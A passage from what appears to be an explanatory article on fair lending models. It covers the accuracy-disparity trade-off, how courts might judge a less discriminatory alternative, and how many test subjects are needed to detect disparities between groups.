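Here n1 and n0 are the sizes of the groups, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with positive and negative labels.

In the two-group example, 60 percent of group 1 and 40 percent of the other group have a positive label. With v = 1, the limit is 0.80, which corresponds to 90 percent accuracy. A lender who knew every label could start with perfect decisions, which have a disparity of 0.20. Rejecting a third of the good borrowers in group 1 would then equalize the approval rates but misclassify about 10 percent of all applicants.

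Laufer and colleagues conclude that a trade-off is unavoidable only for models that are already extremely accurate. In their calculation, however, the alternative classifier can use the labels it is supposed to predict. A classifier that uses only the features in the example can reach at most 71.25 percent accuracy without a parity constraint and 70 percent with one. According to the theorem, a classifier with zero disparity and 71.25 percent accuracy exists, but no lender could build it. The result refutes the argument that arithmetic alone rules out an alternative, and Laufer and colleagues warn against concluding more from it.

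They also prove that finding the least discriminatory classifier is NP-complete, even for a company that knows the whole population. The problem resembles choosing numbers from a long list so that they add up to an exact total. A company can still efficiently find a classifier arbitrarily close to the best one, so the difficulty disappears if the law ignores trivial improvements. This result also assumes full knowledge of the population, so it doesn't establish how much a company can learn from a sample.

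### Judging an alternative in court

A plaintiff can nearly always find a model that looks better on existing data. As long as no two applicants are identical, a rule can be perfectly accurate on one dataset by memorizing its labels and have zero disparity on another by accepting everybody in it. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by its reasonably projected performance on new people. Its projected accuracy must be at least as high as the existing model's, and its projected disparity must be significantly lower.

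Data collected after deployment can also make a company appear to have passed over a much better model when it did not. If a plaintiff tests each of the 59 rejected models from the earlier example, in which all 60 have a true disparity of 0.10, on 500 new applicants per group, the lowest observed disparity will again be about 0.03, while the deployed model will show about 0.10. Laufer and colleagues argue that courts should use data from before deployment to decide whether a company did anything wrong, but that later data may help decide which model it should use from now on.

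### How far the gains held on new data

Laufer and colleagues tested a simple search on the Adult and German credit data. They trained 100 models on one part of the data, chose the one with the lowest disparity on a second part, and measured it on a third. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the 100.

| Model and source of variation | Adult: disparity | Adult: usefulness | Adult: chose the best model | German: disparity | German: chose the best model |
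|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled data | −0.045 | −0.011 | 73% | −0.002 | 1.1% |
| Logistic regression, resampled data | −0.017 | −0.019 | 64% | −0.014 | 1.8% |
| Random forest, new random seeds | −0.006 | +0.013 | 30% | +0.002 | 0.4% |
| Random forest, resampled data | −0.010 | +0.012 | 37% | −0.006 | 1.3% |

All four reductions on Adult were statistically significant, and the random forests also became slightly more useful. None of the changes on the German data was significant, and the search found the model with the lowest disparity on the third part about as often as a random guess would (1 percent of the time). The German dataset is small, and its models had little disparity to remove.

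The significance tests repeated the search 2,000 times with the same three parts of the data. They account for luck in which models the search considered but not in which people were in the test set, so the smallest gains on Adult are less certain than they appear.

Even on Adult, the search usually rejected a random forest that turned out to have less disparity than the chosen one. Some scholars have suggested penalizing companies that considered and rejected a less discriminatory model. Laufer and colleagues disagree, because a company searching in good faith will often reject one.

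### How many people a test needs

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, propose measuring a classifier's bias by the number of people needed to detect it. For two rates a and b, the standard approximation they use is

N = ½ × [(z₁ + z₂) / (arcsin √a − arcsin √b)]².

The values z₁ and z₂ depend on the permitted rate of false alarms and the desired chance of detection. In one example, a face recognition system had true positive rates of 65.0 percent for Asian women and 79.8 percent for Asian men. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level requires 154 people per group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting this gap. The same system's rates for Black women and men were only 1.2 points apart, and detecting that gap under the same conditions requires 13,708 people per group.

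The formula applies to approval rates too. Near one half, it gives the following results.

| Disparity to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 110 |
| 0.10 | 430 |
| 0.05 | 1,700 |
| 0.02 | 10,700 |
| 0.01 | 42,800 |

Lower approval rates make the same difference easier to detect, so distinguishing rates of 10 and 12 percent requires about 4,200 people per group instead of 10,700.

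Showing that one model has less disparity than another is harder than measuring the disparity of one model. If the true difference is 0.02, testing the models on separate samples takes about 21,400 people per group for each model. Testing both on the same people takes about 4,300 per group if the models give different predictions for one person in ten, because people who get the same prediction from both don't affect the difference. Most of the improvements in the Adult experiment were smaller than 0.02.

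### Are the gains large enough?

Skeptics also doubt that these searches reduce disparity by a meaningful amount. A stopping rule can't show that they do, because it would also end a search that achieved nothing. The results on Adult show that the gains can be real, and training is cheap on small datasets. Hays and colleagues estimate that renting computers for their roughly four million models would cost about $165. Test data are scarcer than computing power, and every additional model increases the chance that the best result is due to luck.

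Lenders often have hundreds of thousands or millions of records, and Hays and colleagues expect retrained models to differ less with that much data, which would leave lenders less to choose from. Retraining offers the most choice when the training sample is small, but a company with little training data usually has little test data too, so it is least able to tell which models are better.

Constraining disparity during training may reduce it more than searching retrained models does. On the mortgage data, Fairlearn lowered the average disparity of logistic regression from 0.300 to 0.241, while accuracy fell from 73.4 to 73.3 percent. Choosing the best of 60 unconstrained models would have lowered disparity by about 0.05, even if it had been measured perfectly. Hays and colleagues suggest that a company should work on other parts of model development once retraining no longer brings much improvement.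 They add that a regulator could reasonably criticize a company for training a million models when a hundred would have achieved nearly the same result.
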